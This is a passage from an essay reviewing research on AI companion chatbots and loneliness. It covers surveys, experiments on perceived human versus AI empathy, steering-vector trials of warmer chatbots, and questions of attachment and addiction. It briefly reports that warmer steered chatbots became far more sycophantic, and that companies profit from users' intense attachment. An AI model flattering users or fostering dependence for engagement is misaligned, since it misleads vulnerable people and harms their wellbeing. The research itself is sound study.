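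Most people in the Berridge survey felt the same way when asked to imagine having dementia and a carer who let them believe that an artificial companion was human. Of those who answered, 69% said they would be uncomfortable and 31% comfortable. The most common answer, from 44% of all respondents, was "very uncomfortable". Since people differ, carers could ask them while they still understand the question and follow their answers later. This is harder to do if a woman who once said no is now frightened every evening and calms down only when the machine talks to her. Her earlier wishes and her present fear both deserve respect, and neither the Sparrows nor their critics have an easy answer for her carers.

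### Products for the few, sold to the many

Companies can use the bedbound man to justify a product they mostly sell to people like the student. Suppose a companion app has a million users, 5% of them like the man and the rest like the student. With the invented numbers above, the first group gains 87,000 units in total and the second loses 570,000. The app would do more good than harm only if more than about a quarter of its users were like the man. Real users are more varied, and many use companions too lightly to gain or lose much.

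That doesn't mean the man should lose his companion. Hospitals give morphine to patients in severe pain, even though supermarkets can't sell it. But a similar rule for companions would require someone to decide who is lonely enough, and isolated people might find it humiliating to apply.

Selling only to isolated people wouldn't remove the problem either. Uğuz (2026), in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, argues that isolated and grieving people are ideal customers because they are more likely to form intense attachments. A company that charges the bedbound man a subscription may lose that income if he finds friends, while a state that gave him a robot cat loses nothing. So the company has a reason to make the third premise false.

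### What the argument permits

If the premises hold, the bedbound man can use his AI companion without apologising for it, and nobody should take it away because they find it sad. The argument doesn't justify his council counting the companion as a visitor, his sister ringing less often, or a design that makes him harder to befriend.

This defence is much weaker for average users, because they usually have some alternative to AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group and spent more time socialising. Most participants had used AI mainly for productivity, so the study didn't test AI companions, but some said they had turned to other people for help they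 would normally have got from AI.

A bedbound man can defend talking to a chatbot on the grounds that he cannot get human company. A nurse can use the same defence at three in the morning, when nobody is available to talk, but not at eight in the evening, when a friend would pick up the phone. She would then need a different defence, such as that she prefers the chatbot and is the best judge of what is good for her.

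## How ordinary users see AI substitutes

Few people who talk to chatbots about personal matters say they prefer them to friends. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, used a YouGov survey of 1,000 American adults who had used AI for personal or social purposes in the past six months. Asked whether they would "rather have a conversation with AI or with friends or family members", 59% chose friends and family, 11% chose AI, and 27% valued both about equally. The survey defined personal use broadly. Two thirds of respondents had used AI to entertain themselves and only 20% had turned to it when lonely, so many weren't using it as a companion.

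American teenagers answered similarly. Common Sense Media's survey of 1,060 teenagers, reported in full in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), asked, "How do conversations with AI companions compare to conversations with your real-life friends?" 67% found them less satisfying, 21% about the same and 10% more satisfying. These figures include the 28% who had never used a companion. Even if all of those non-users answered "less satisfying", at least 54% of users found AI less satisfying than their friends, and the share could be as high as 93%.

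### What people expect AI to do to relationships

People are much more pessimistic about AI's effect on others than on themselves. The Pew Research Center asked three relevant questions, in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, in February 2026 for the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, and in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*.

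| What Pew asked about | Who answered | Better or helps | Neither | Worse or hurts | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How more AI in society will affect people's ability to form meaningful relationships | 5,023 adults | 5% | 25% | 50% | about 20% |
| Whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for support with loneliness | 3,488 adults | 19% | 14% | 39% | 27% |
| Whether using chatbots helps or hurts "your relationships with other people" | 2,605 chatbot users | 13% | 72% | 15% | not offered |

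People may be too optimistic about themselves. But the answers are also compatible, because the last question went to all chatbot users, and only 8% of them use chatbots for companionship. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes can truthfully say that it doesn't affect her friendships and still worry about a lonely neighbour. And since 15% of users reported harm to their relationships, at least 7% of users must have reported harm without using chatbots for companionship. They may have been thinking of something else, such as a partner who resents the time they spend on their phone.

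Young adults, who use chatbots for support the most, are more likely than older adults to have an opinion on whether chatbots help with loneliness, but their opinions are not more negative. In the June 2026 survey, 49% of adults under 30 thought chatbots did more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, against 32% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group was also more likely to say that chatbots help (23% against 11%), since far fewer of them were unsure. Among those who chose a side, 68% of adults under 30 and 74% of those aged 65 and over thought chatbots did more harm. Asian Americans were the only racial or ethnic group in which more people thought chatbots helped with loneliness (37%) than hurt (25%), though Pew interviewed only those who speak English.

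### Who uses AI for company

People who use AI for company differ from those who don't mainly in using AI more for everything, and they also tend to be younger. In the British survey by Kirk and colleagues, heavy users of AI were eleven times as likely as others to have sought company or emotional support from it. The odds fell by about 2% with each extra year of age, so a 60-year-old's odds were a little over half of a 30-year-old's. In the Elon survey, 38% of internet users aged 30 to 49 had used AI for personal purposes, compared with 14% of those aged 65 and over. Such use was somewhat more common among men than women, and among graduates than people who left education after school.

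Older users also tend to be better educated than non-users. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) compares 168 people aged 60 to 89 who used AI for companionship with 259 who didn't, in what appears to be a Chinese sample. The two groups were similar in age and sex, but 18% of users had only a primary education or less, compared with 31% of non-users. These patterns suggest that many people come to AI companionship because they already have the software open and know how to use it, not only because they are lonely.

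Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder, expects the stigma around AI companions to fade. The stigma around chatbots in general already seems weak. When Gottfried and colleagues asked 2,502 Americans why they don't use chatbots, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, and only 14% said that fear of being judged by other people played any part. People might answer differently about romantic chatbots.

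### Average users and heavy users

The typical user in these surveys is a light user. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who talk to AI socially. They spent an average of 5.5 hours a week with their AI companion, with a standard deviation of 7.5 hours. Because nobody can talk for less than zero hours, a standard deviation larger than the average suggests that most people fall below the average and a few are far above it. For instance, the average and standard deviation would be exactly the same if 90 of every 100 users talked for 3 hours a week and the other 10 for 28 hours. Those 10 would account for just over half of all the hours.

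Suppose, using invented figures, that the chatbot makes each light user 0.1 SD less lonely and each heavy user 0.8 SD lonelier. The average user becomes 0.01 SD less lonely, so a study that reported only this average would make the product look harmless. Ninety per cent of users would also say, correctly, that it was good for them. But if we average over hours of conversation instead of people, the effect is an increase in loneliness of about 0.36 SD. A company that wants more hours would have good reason to cater to the ten heavy users.

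It is hard to establish whether heavy use harms people, because loneliness could also cause heavy use. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that a chatbot's effects depend on how people use it and how vulnerable they are. In a trial lasting several weeks, some patterns of heavy or emotionally expressive use were associated with more reliance and loneliness, while others seemed to bring short-term relief.

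Opinion surveys include very few of the people most worth worrying about. Of the 758 teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey who had used AI companions, 80% spent more time with friends than with companions. Another 6% spent more time with companions, including 1%, or about eight teenagers, who spent much more. Even those eight may not have been heavy users, since a teenager who sees no friends and opens a chatbot once a week still spends more time with the chatbot.

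A small share can still be a lot of people, as Robb and Mann point out. In the Elon survey, 7% said AI at times made them feel lonely, and 6% that it at times discouraged them from talking to others. The 7% amounts to about 2% of American adults online, or nearly five million people if 250 million adults use the internet. "At times" could mean twice a year, so most of the five million may have come to no real harm. But the survey covered only people who had used AI in the past six months, so it missed anyone who had quit before then because AI made them miserable.

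### The same words under a different label

People may prefer friends to AI either because friends say better things or because friends are human. Surveys can't separate these explanations, so researchers show participants the same message, changing only the stated author.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), about 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. People who believed a human had written the advice rated it 0.27 SD more empathic than people who believed an AI had. An average rating from the first group would be higher than about 61% of those from the second. Advice labelled "human + AI" was rated no better than advice labelled as AI alone. The label made no difference to how easy people found the advice to understand, so they weren't marking down everything about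 it.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described their own emotional situations and got a sympathetic reply. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some people that a human had. Those people found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, than the others did. The effect appeared with short and long replies, different delays and several language models. Some participants suspected, unprompted, that the supposed human had used AI to help write the reply, and they rated it lower.

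The label saying who wrote a reply mattered mainly when the reply expressed shared feeling and care. This fits the objection that real contact has a value that simulations can't provide. Advice such as "You could ask your manager for a meeting on Monday" is equally useful whoever writes it, but "my heart sank when I read this" is true only if the writer felt that way.

Other experiments also vary who actually wrote the words. In a 2024 study in *PNAS*, Yin and colleagues asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with, then gave each of them a reply from a human or an AI, labelled correctly or incorrectly. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, and the AI label made them feel less heard. If the AI's wording adds $a$ points to a rating and the AI label takes away $b$, then

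$$\text{honest AI rating} - \text{honest human rating} = a - b$$

Rubin and colleagues held the wording fixed, so they measured only the penalty for labeling a response as AI. A person who knowingly chats with an AI experiences both that penalty and the advantage of the AI's wording. In Yin's study the two roughly canceled out, and people felt about equally heard by a human and an AI when both were labeled truthfully.

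Onlookers seem to judge a comforting message more by its wording than by whether a person or an AI wrote it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people read replies addressed to someone else. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate even when they knew who had written each one, and even when the human writers were trained crisis responders. However, the raters were not the people who needed comforting, and those people may respond differently.

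### Why people rate AI higher and still choose a person

Most of these experiments assigned people a reply, but when Rubin and colleagues let people choose, those looking for emotional engagement consistently picked a human over an AI. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) studied this choice in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Participants imagined a painful event, such as arriving to visit their father and finding he had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from one of two decks, correctly labeled "HUMAN" and "AI", and rated the reply on it. Each person did this 16 or 20 times.

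| Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose the human deck | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 196 students | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 195 students | Crisis responders and other highly rated writers | 62.1% | 0.18 |

In all three studies, people chose humans more often than AI but rated the AI's replies higher. They also thought the AI had put in more effort. The AI's lead in ratings shrank a great deal in the third study, which had better human writers but also used different events, half of them happy. Much of the AI's advantage therefore probably came from being compared with students who had to reply to twenty sad stories.

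One explanation for the mismatch is that people want somebody to care about them, and accept a clumsier message to get that. Another is that they wrongly expect the AI's replies to be worse. People who underestimate the AI should switch to it after reading a few of its replies, whereas people who want to be cared about should keep choosing humans, even when that has drawbacks. The evidence leans towards the first explanation. Nearly everyone in Wenger's studies tried the AI deck at least once, but they still chose humans more often overall. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* reports that participants in Rubin's research were willing to wait days or weeks for a human's reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately.

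The preference is modest, though. On average, people chose the human deck 57% of the time, or 11 or 12 times out of 20, and a quarter of the adults in the first study mostly chose AI. Curiosity about both decks would push everyone towards an even split, so the experiment may understate how strongly people feel. The ratings are also limited because people rated only the replies they had chosen, and they may have chosen AI for the events they thought it would handle well.

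In a further study, Wenger and colleagues asked 148 adults to describe six events from their own lives and choose who should respond to each, and later sent them real replies about two of the events. This is closer to how people seek support, but the human responder was still a stranger paid to write one message. A friend whom a nurse might ring knows her manager's name and will ask next week how it went.

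A friend is also less available than a chatbot, since she may be asleep or tired of hearing about someone's manager. Some people in the Elon survey talked to AI to avoid burdening others, including one who could "cry to it instead of bothering my husband", and 39% had told AI things they wouldn't tell other people. So someone can prefer human sympathy, and say so in surveys, but still spend most evenings with a chatbot because it requires nothing in return.

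### Seeing a mind in the machine

In the Elon survey, 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being. Others enjoyed talking to chatbots without believing this. One user wrote that AI doesn't care but is "good at making me feel like it does".

Sahandi and Banks sorted their 467 users into five groups by how close they felt to the AI, what they got out of talking to it, how useful they wanted it to be, and how much they thought it could feel things such as fear or joy. The table gives average scores out of 7. "Closeness" is how much people said talking to the AI made them feel connected and cared for.

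| Type of user | Share of users | Belief that the AI can feel | Closeness | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.13 | 2.67 | 4.05 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 1.69 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.43 | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 3.36 | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 3.94 | 6.00 | 2.63 |

The most attached users also scored highest on wanting the AI to be useful, so people don't seem to divide into those who want a tool and those who want a friend. No group's average belief that the AI has feelings was above 4, the midpoint of the scale. Sahandi and Banks conclude that deep companionship doesn't require users to see the AI as having a mind.

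That conclusion is a little too strong. The most attached group scored 3.94 and the most detached 1.13, so attachment and belief in a mind do tend to go together. The most attached group also had only about 30 members, and its average, near the midpoint, could mean that all of them were unsure or that half firmly believed and half firmly didn't. The difference matters because the worry about false comfort applies only to the believers.

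Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, tested whether people are more open to an AI companion when they believe it has a mind. They told 46 people, nearly all new to AI companions, either that a Replika character called Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion" or that it was a program without either. After chatting with Jackie for fifteen minutes, those told it had a mind saw somewhat more potential for a bond with it, but no more potential for it to enrich their lives. Most people in both groups were sceptical. The study offers only a hint, because it is very small and the descriptions didn't reliably change whether people thought Jackie had a mind.

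Experienced users may relate to a new chatbot in the way they are used to. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk to a plain, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. If this holds more widely, removing a companion's name and flirtatious personality might do less than hoped to prevent attachment, at least among people already used to having one.

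### How far users can judge their own interests

People are good judges of how a conversation felt. In the Elon survey, 77% said they often or sometimes felt better after talking to AI, and 16% said they often or sometimes felt worse. A hedonist should count the better feelings in AI's favour. People also know what they want. A desire theorist should take seriously that most users would rather talk to friends and family, especially since people in Wenger's experiments kept that preference after seeing how well the AI could write.

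Users are much worse placed to notice slow harm, as critics of the consumer-choice defence point out. For example, differences between the five groups of users accounted for 34% of the variation in how close and cared for people said the AI made them feel, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. To answer the closeness question, people had to judge the AI's effect on them, so those who loved their companion gave it credit. The loneliness questions covered only how often people had felt isolated or left out in the past two weeks. The most attached users were the least lonely, which might mean that their companions helped them, or that people with fuller lives also get more out of a chatbot.

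A user's judgement is also less independent when the chatbot helps form it. In the Elon survey, 35% said their AI sometimes agreed with them too much, and 20% had used AI to assess whether their AI use was healthy.

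## Whether the comfort lasts

The nurse went to bed feeling better after talking to ChatGPT, but she can't easily tell whether talking to it regularly in the evenings would leave her less lonely after a week, a month or a year. Researchers have run studies of each length, and chatbots generally seem to have helped less in the longer ones.

### One session and one week

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which paid online participants spent fifteen minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. The researchers told another group that the AI they were chatting with was a person, and analysed only those who believed it. Everyone rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 just before and just after.

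| Fifteen minutes of... | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with a stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking to the AI reduced loneliness by 6.8 points and talking to a stranger reduced it by 7.1, about 0.25 SD each. The drop after YouTube was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. The groups were small, so the AI could be several points better or worse than the stranger. The comparison was also undemanding, because the stranger was a paid participant in the same study and nobody talked to a friend.

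People who chatted with the AI ended up less lonely than they had predicted. Some people may therefore underestimate these products and avoid a chatbot that would have cheered them up.

In a longer experiment, the team had 314 people chat with an AI companion for fifteen minutes a day for a week, while a control group of 362 only reported their loneliness once a day. On average, each chat lowered loneliness from 36.6 to 30.7. Chatting still lowered it on the seventh day, although the drop was largest on the first.

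The relief didn't build up from day to day, however. Loneliness fell by roughly a point a day in both groups, and no faster among the people who chatted. Their loneliness averaged 36.6 before their sessions, while the control group averaged 37.1 on day two and 33.1 on day five. So by the next day, people who had chatted seem to have been about as lonely as people who hadn't.

The researchers' wording has become more careful. The 2024 working paper said a companion "consistently reduces loneliness" over a week, while the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), refers to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". In a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the lead researcher, De Freitas, now describes the relief as acute rather than durable.

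De Freitas and colleagues think a chat with an AI helps mostly because people feel heard, meaning that someone seems to understand what they think and feel and to respond with attention and respect. To test this, they gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots running on the same model: a caring companion, an assistant instructed to show no emotion, or a chatbot that would only do tasks like arithmetic and grammar.

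| Chatbot | Fall in loneliness | Felt heard (0–100) | Rated performance (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring companion | 8.7 | 71 | 82 |
| Unemotional assistant | 2.1 | 25 | 69 |
| Arithmetic and grammar only | −0.5 | 12 | 51 |

The companion chatbot reduced loneliness about four times as much as the assistant did. How heard people felt accounted for more of this difference than how competent the chatbot seemed. The first finding is solid because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random. The explanation is less certain because people rated their loneliness and how heard they felt at the same time, so feeling less lonely may have led them to rate the chatbot more favorably.

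Fortune (2026) quotes the researcher Nicholas Epley, who thinks that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the "sense of being known by another person" and so creates no meaningful connection. He and De Freitas could both be right, because the nurse might feel that ChatGPT had understood everything she said and still not feel that anybody knew her.

### Two and three weeks

Many new university students have left their old friends behind and haven't yet made new ones. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports an experiment with 296 first-term students. For two weeks, one group texted another first-term student every day, one texted a chatbot called Sam, and one wrote a single sentence in a journal. The researchers instructed Sam to behave like an ideal friend, who listens, validates feelings and checks in.

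Only the students who texted a person were less lonely on day 15, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the drop at about 9%. Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam, the chatbot, than after writing in the journal, the same kind of lift that De Freitas and colleagues had found. But two weeks of chatting with Sam did no more for loneliness than the journal did.

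Sam's messages contained more empathy than the human partners' did. But the students were much less likely to show empathy towards Sam than towards a person, and Li suspects that people need to give support as well as get it. That would fit with what the philosophers Lott and Hasselberger argue, that people flourish by loving others as well as by being loved. The experiment doesn't test Li's idea directly, because Sam and a fellow student differ in many other ways.

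One such difference is that a fellow student can become a friend. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a third of the human group swapped contact details at the end. The partners had also met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, which may have given them an advantage. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, so the results may not apply to people who are.

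De Freitas, whose own findings point the other way, also raises the point about the meeting and adds that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. The meeting seems to me the more serious caveat, because Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a chatbot with a memory and found that the memory made no difference to their emotional or social health.

Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), had people spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion app, or playing non-social word games such as Wordle. Of the 183 who started, 155 finished. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a broader measure that covers friendships, belonging and family. For part of the study, the Replika users felt a stronger need for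 company and support than the players did, but this difference was gone by the last day.

This trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. If Replika reduced loneliness by 0.25 SD, the reduction De Freitas and colleagues found after a single session, a trial of this size would miss it about two times out of three.

Replika users' opinions may also be a poor guide to whether the chatbot helped them. Those who saw it as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends. But they showed no corresponding change on the social health questionnaire, which covered the same relationships without mentioning Replika. The questionnaire may have missed a real improvement, or people who liked the chatbot may have credited it with one that hadn't happened.

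### How researchers made a chatbot warmer or colder

Kirk and colleagues ran the largest experiment so far, two trials with 3,534 British adults in the spring of 2025. They studied the effects of talking for weeks to relationship-seeking AI, meaning a model that acts as if it wants a bond, through warmth, claimed feelings and personal disclosure.

They could have simply told a chatbot to be friendly, but users can undo such instructions by asking it to behave differently. The team instead changed the model's internal workings. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Using about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one not, the researchers trained another list of numbers, $v$, known as a steering vector. Adding $v$ to the activations makes relationship-seeking replies more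 likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. During the experiment, the activations $h$ at one of the middle layers became

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The value of $\lambda$ sets how much the chatbot seeks a relationship with the user. The team used five settings from −1 to +1, and at 0 the model behaves as usual. To give an invented example, if the nurse described her bad shift at −1, the chatbot might list ways to raise a problem with a manager. At +1, it might say that it was very sad to hear this and that it had had days like that too. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner, models with ordinary instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

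Turning up the dial also raised the model's score on a test of sycophancy, from 37% to 89% across a slightly wider range of settings than the trials used. So people may have responded differently to the warmer versions partly because the chatbot agreed with them more.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Besides the dial setting, the researchers randomly decided whether each person discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

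### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the urge to return to it). The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes more than he did ten years ago and enjoy them less.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after every session how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which was how strongly people agreed at the end of each week that they felt sad the conversations were over. The table compares people who had the warmer versions ($\lambda$ above 0) with those who had the colder ones ($\lambda$ below 0). The scales run from 0 to 100, except in the last two rows.

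| Measure | Difference between warmer and colder versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was, whole month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood, whole month | +10.3, shrinking over time |
| Separation distress, whole month | +6.0, growing over time |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
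| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

The warmer chatbots were more engaging at first, but lost most of that advantage, about equally because people slowly got bored with them and because people slowly came to like the colder ones more. People also became sadder each week about the conversations ending, and a little more so with the warmer chatbots.

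Most of this rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, and people often feel sad when something ends. The researchers note that excitement also fades in good marriages while attachment grows. They think the chatbot case is different because participants felt less understood as the weeks went by, whereas people in a deepening relationship should feel more understood. This decline also matters for the idea that feeling heard is what relieves loneliness, since it suggests that the feeling wears off.

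At the end of the study, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had met it only once. But people who used the warmer versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people who used the colder ones, so this test only partly supports the attachment explanation.

The team also checked whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. The two rose together for 45% of people and fell together for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign that dependence is forming.

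That 23% is about what we would see if everyone's ratings had drifted up and down at random, so it doesn't mean that nearly a quarter of users were getting hooked. The differences between randomly assigned groups are better evidence. For every 23 people who got a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one, about one more showed this pattern. When the warmer chatbot also discussed emotional topics, as companions usually do, it was one more for every 11. The first result is not very strong statistically, but the second is considerably stronger.

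The warmer chatbots made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health, which the team scored using standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social ties. They put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month too.

People who discussed their feelings finished the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD. The emotional conversations didn't necessarily hurt them. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed feelings were no worse off and those who discussed politics were slightly better off, so discussing British policy with a chatbot for a month may be mildly good for people. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the trials.

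It is also the study's closest comparison between a month of chatbot use and no chatbot, because everyone in the main trial talked to one. The trial therefore shows quite convincingly that making a chatbot act like a friend doesn't improve its users' health over a month, but it provides much less evidence about whether having a chatbot to talk to is better than having none.

Four weeks with the warmer versions changed what people believed. Their users placed the chatbot about 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and were about 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious, though most still didn't think so. The shift should still trouble anyone who worries about comfort that rests on a false belief.

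### Training on first impressions

Companies often train chatbots on ratings that people give after a single conversation. In the Kirk trial, a warmer chatbot had an 11-point advantage over a colder one after one session, but only a 4-point advantage after a month. A company that relied on the one-session result would make its chatbot warmer than its regular users would like.

The gap closed by about a third of a point per session. At that rate, it would have disappeared after about 31 sessions, or just over six weeks with one session each weekday. Nobody has checked whether it would, and people may well stop getting bored long before then. Still, a company that made its chatbot plainer might lose less than it would expect from its early tests.

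Most of Chai's experiments on its users lasted about twelve hours, and Slingshot's lasted about 48, so both measured people's reactions while the novelty was fresh. Longer tests would help only if they didn't rely on retention alone, because people come back to things they want, including some they no longer enjoy much. If users start to want a chatbot more but enjoy it less, a company that switched from first-day ratings to thirty-day retention could replace one misleading measure with another. It would do better to ask people who have used the chatbot for a month whether they like it and how they are doing.

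From the start, people in the trial found moderately warm chatbots the most engaging. They also grew most attached to them, and the warmest setting put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a dial setting of about 0.3, a good part of the way to the 0.5 setting at which people responded most strongly and grew most attached.

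### Heavier users, over a month and a year

In the trials above, the researchers decided roughly how much people should use the chatbot. Other studies look at what happens to people who choose to use it more.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial by OpenAI and MIT in which the heaviest users were lonelier. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. The average participant used the chatbot for about five minutes a day, the minimum the researchers had asked for, and the heaviest user for about 28 minutes.

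People in the trial were very slightly less lonely at the end than at the start. But all of them used a chatbot, so the change could have been due to the season or anything else that happened that month. The heavier users were lonelier, even after accounting for how lonely they were at the start, and they were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

The early version of the paper also reported that people who used voice did better than people who typed, and that personal conversations left people slightly lonelier. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), which appears to be a later version, says in its abstract that the assigned conditions had no significant effects, but it keeps the finding about heavier users. This is awkward because the dropped results were the ones supported by random assignment, and the remaining finding is a correlation.

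A longer study can at least show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Each time, they asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes, such as company or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they felt. Between 26% and 30% had used chatbots this way in each period.

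People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. It looks as if loneliness leads people to use chatbots, which then makes them lonelier.

The evidence that chatbot use increases isolation is weaker than the evidence that isolation increases chatbot use. Both effects appeared when the researchers measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't significantly reduce their connection. Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that feelings of isolation change more easily than a person's settled view of her social life. That is plausible, but the single-question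 result could also be a fluke. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

Even if chatbot use reliably came before greater loneliness, that wouldn't prove the chatbots caused it. Suppose the nurse falls out with her closest friend in March. She starts talking to ChatGPT most evenings in April, and by August she is lonelier still because the friendship is over. Her chatbot use came before the extra loneliness and predicted it, but the quarrel caused both. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the researchers asked about major events, such as moving house and breaking up with a partner, and that these didn't lead to more chatbot use. But surveys can't ask about everything, and most friendships end without an event that a survey would list.

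### Attachment, dependence and addiction

Heavy users of AI companions may be attached, dependent or addicted, though people often describe them simply as addicted. An attached user seeks out the companion for comfort and would grieve if it disappeared. Attachment alone is not a reason for treatment, since most people are attached to their families. A dependent user struggles to cope without the companion. An addicted user keeps using it although it is seriously damaging her life.

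The evidence for attachment is fairly good, at least among people who choose to use a companion app. De Freitas describes a survey in which Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship they were asked about. In another study, Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, though less than losing a beloved pet. De Freitas argues that companions attract unusually strong attachment because they respond like a person, are always available and never seem to judge. But the Replika users in these surveys were still using the app, and people who had tried it and felt nothing had probably left.

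There is much less evidence of addiction, at least among ordinary people who start using a chatbot because a researcher asks them to. Four weeks after their trial ended, Guingrich and Graziano asked people whether they had carried on with their daily task. Of those who replied, 62% of the word-game group had kept playing, at least for a while, compared with 22% of the Replika group. In Li's experiment, very few students went on talking to Sam. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the average score for emotional dependence after a week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

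Companions could still be addictive for some people, just as a minority of people who buy lottery tickets become problem gamblers. If one user in 200 became seriously addicted, there would be about a 70% chance that the follow-up survey of 65 Replika users included none of them. The Kirk trial would have had around ten, too few to affect its averages. The people most at risk are also probably those who seek out a companion on their own. Fang and colleagues found that participants who had already used companion apps became more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than the others did.

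Kirk and colleagues think heavy chatbot use is more likely to be a problem because it takes time from better activities than because it is addictive. They don't claim to have found addiction. People with severe addictions keep wanting something that harms them, but the participants came to no measurable harm. The warmest chatbots also produced less attachment than moderately warm ones, whereas a larger dose of a drug usually makes dependence worse.

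### Why short and long studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies compared chatbots with different alternatives. De Freitas and colleagues found a benefit compared with doing nothing for fifteen minutes, which itself made people lonelier. Li compared Sam with a journal and a potential friend, and Kirk and colleagues compared warmer chatbots with colder ones. A chatbot could easily be better than doing nothing, no better than a journal and worse than a classmate.

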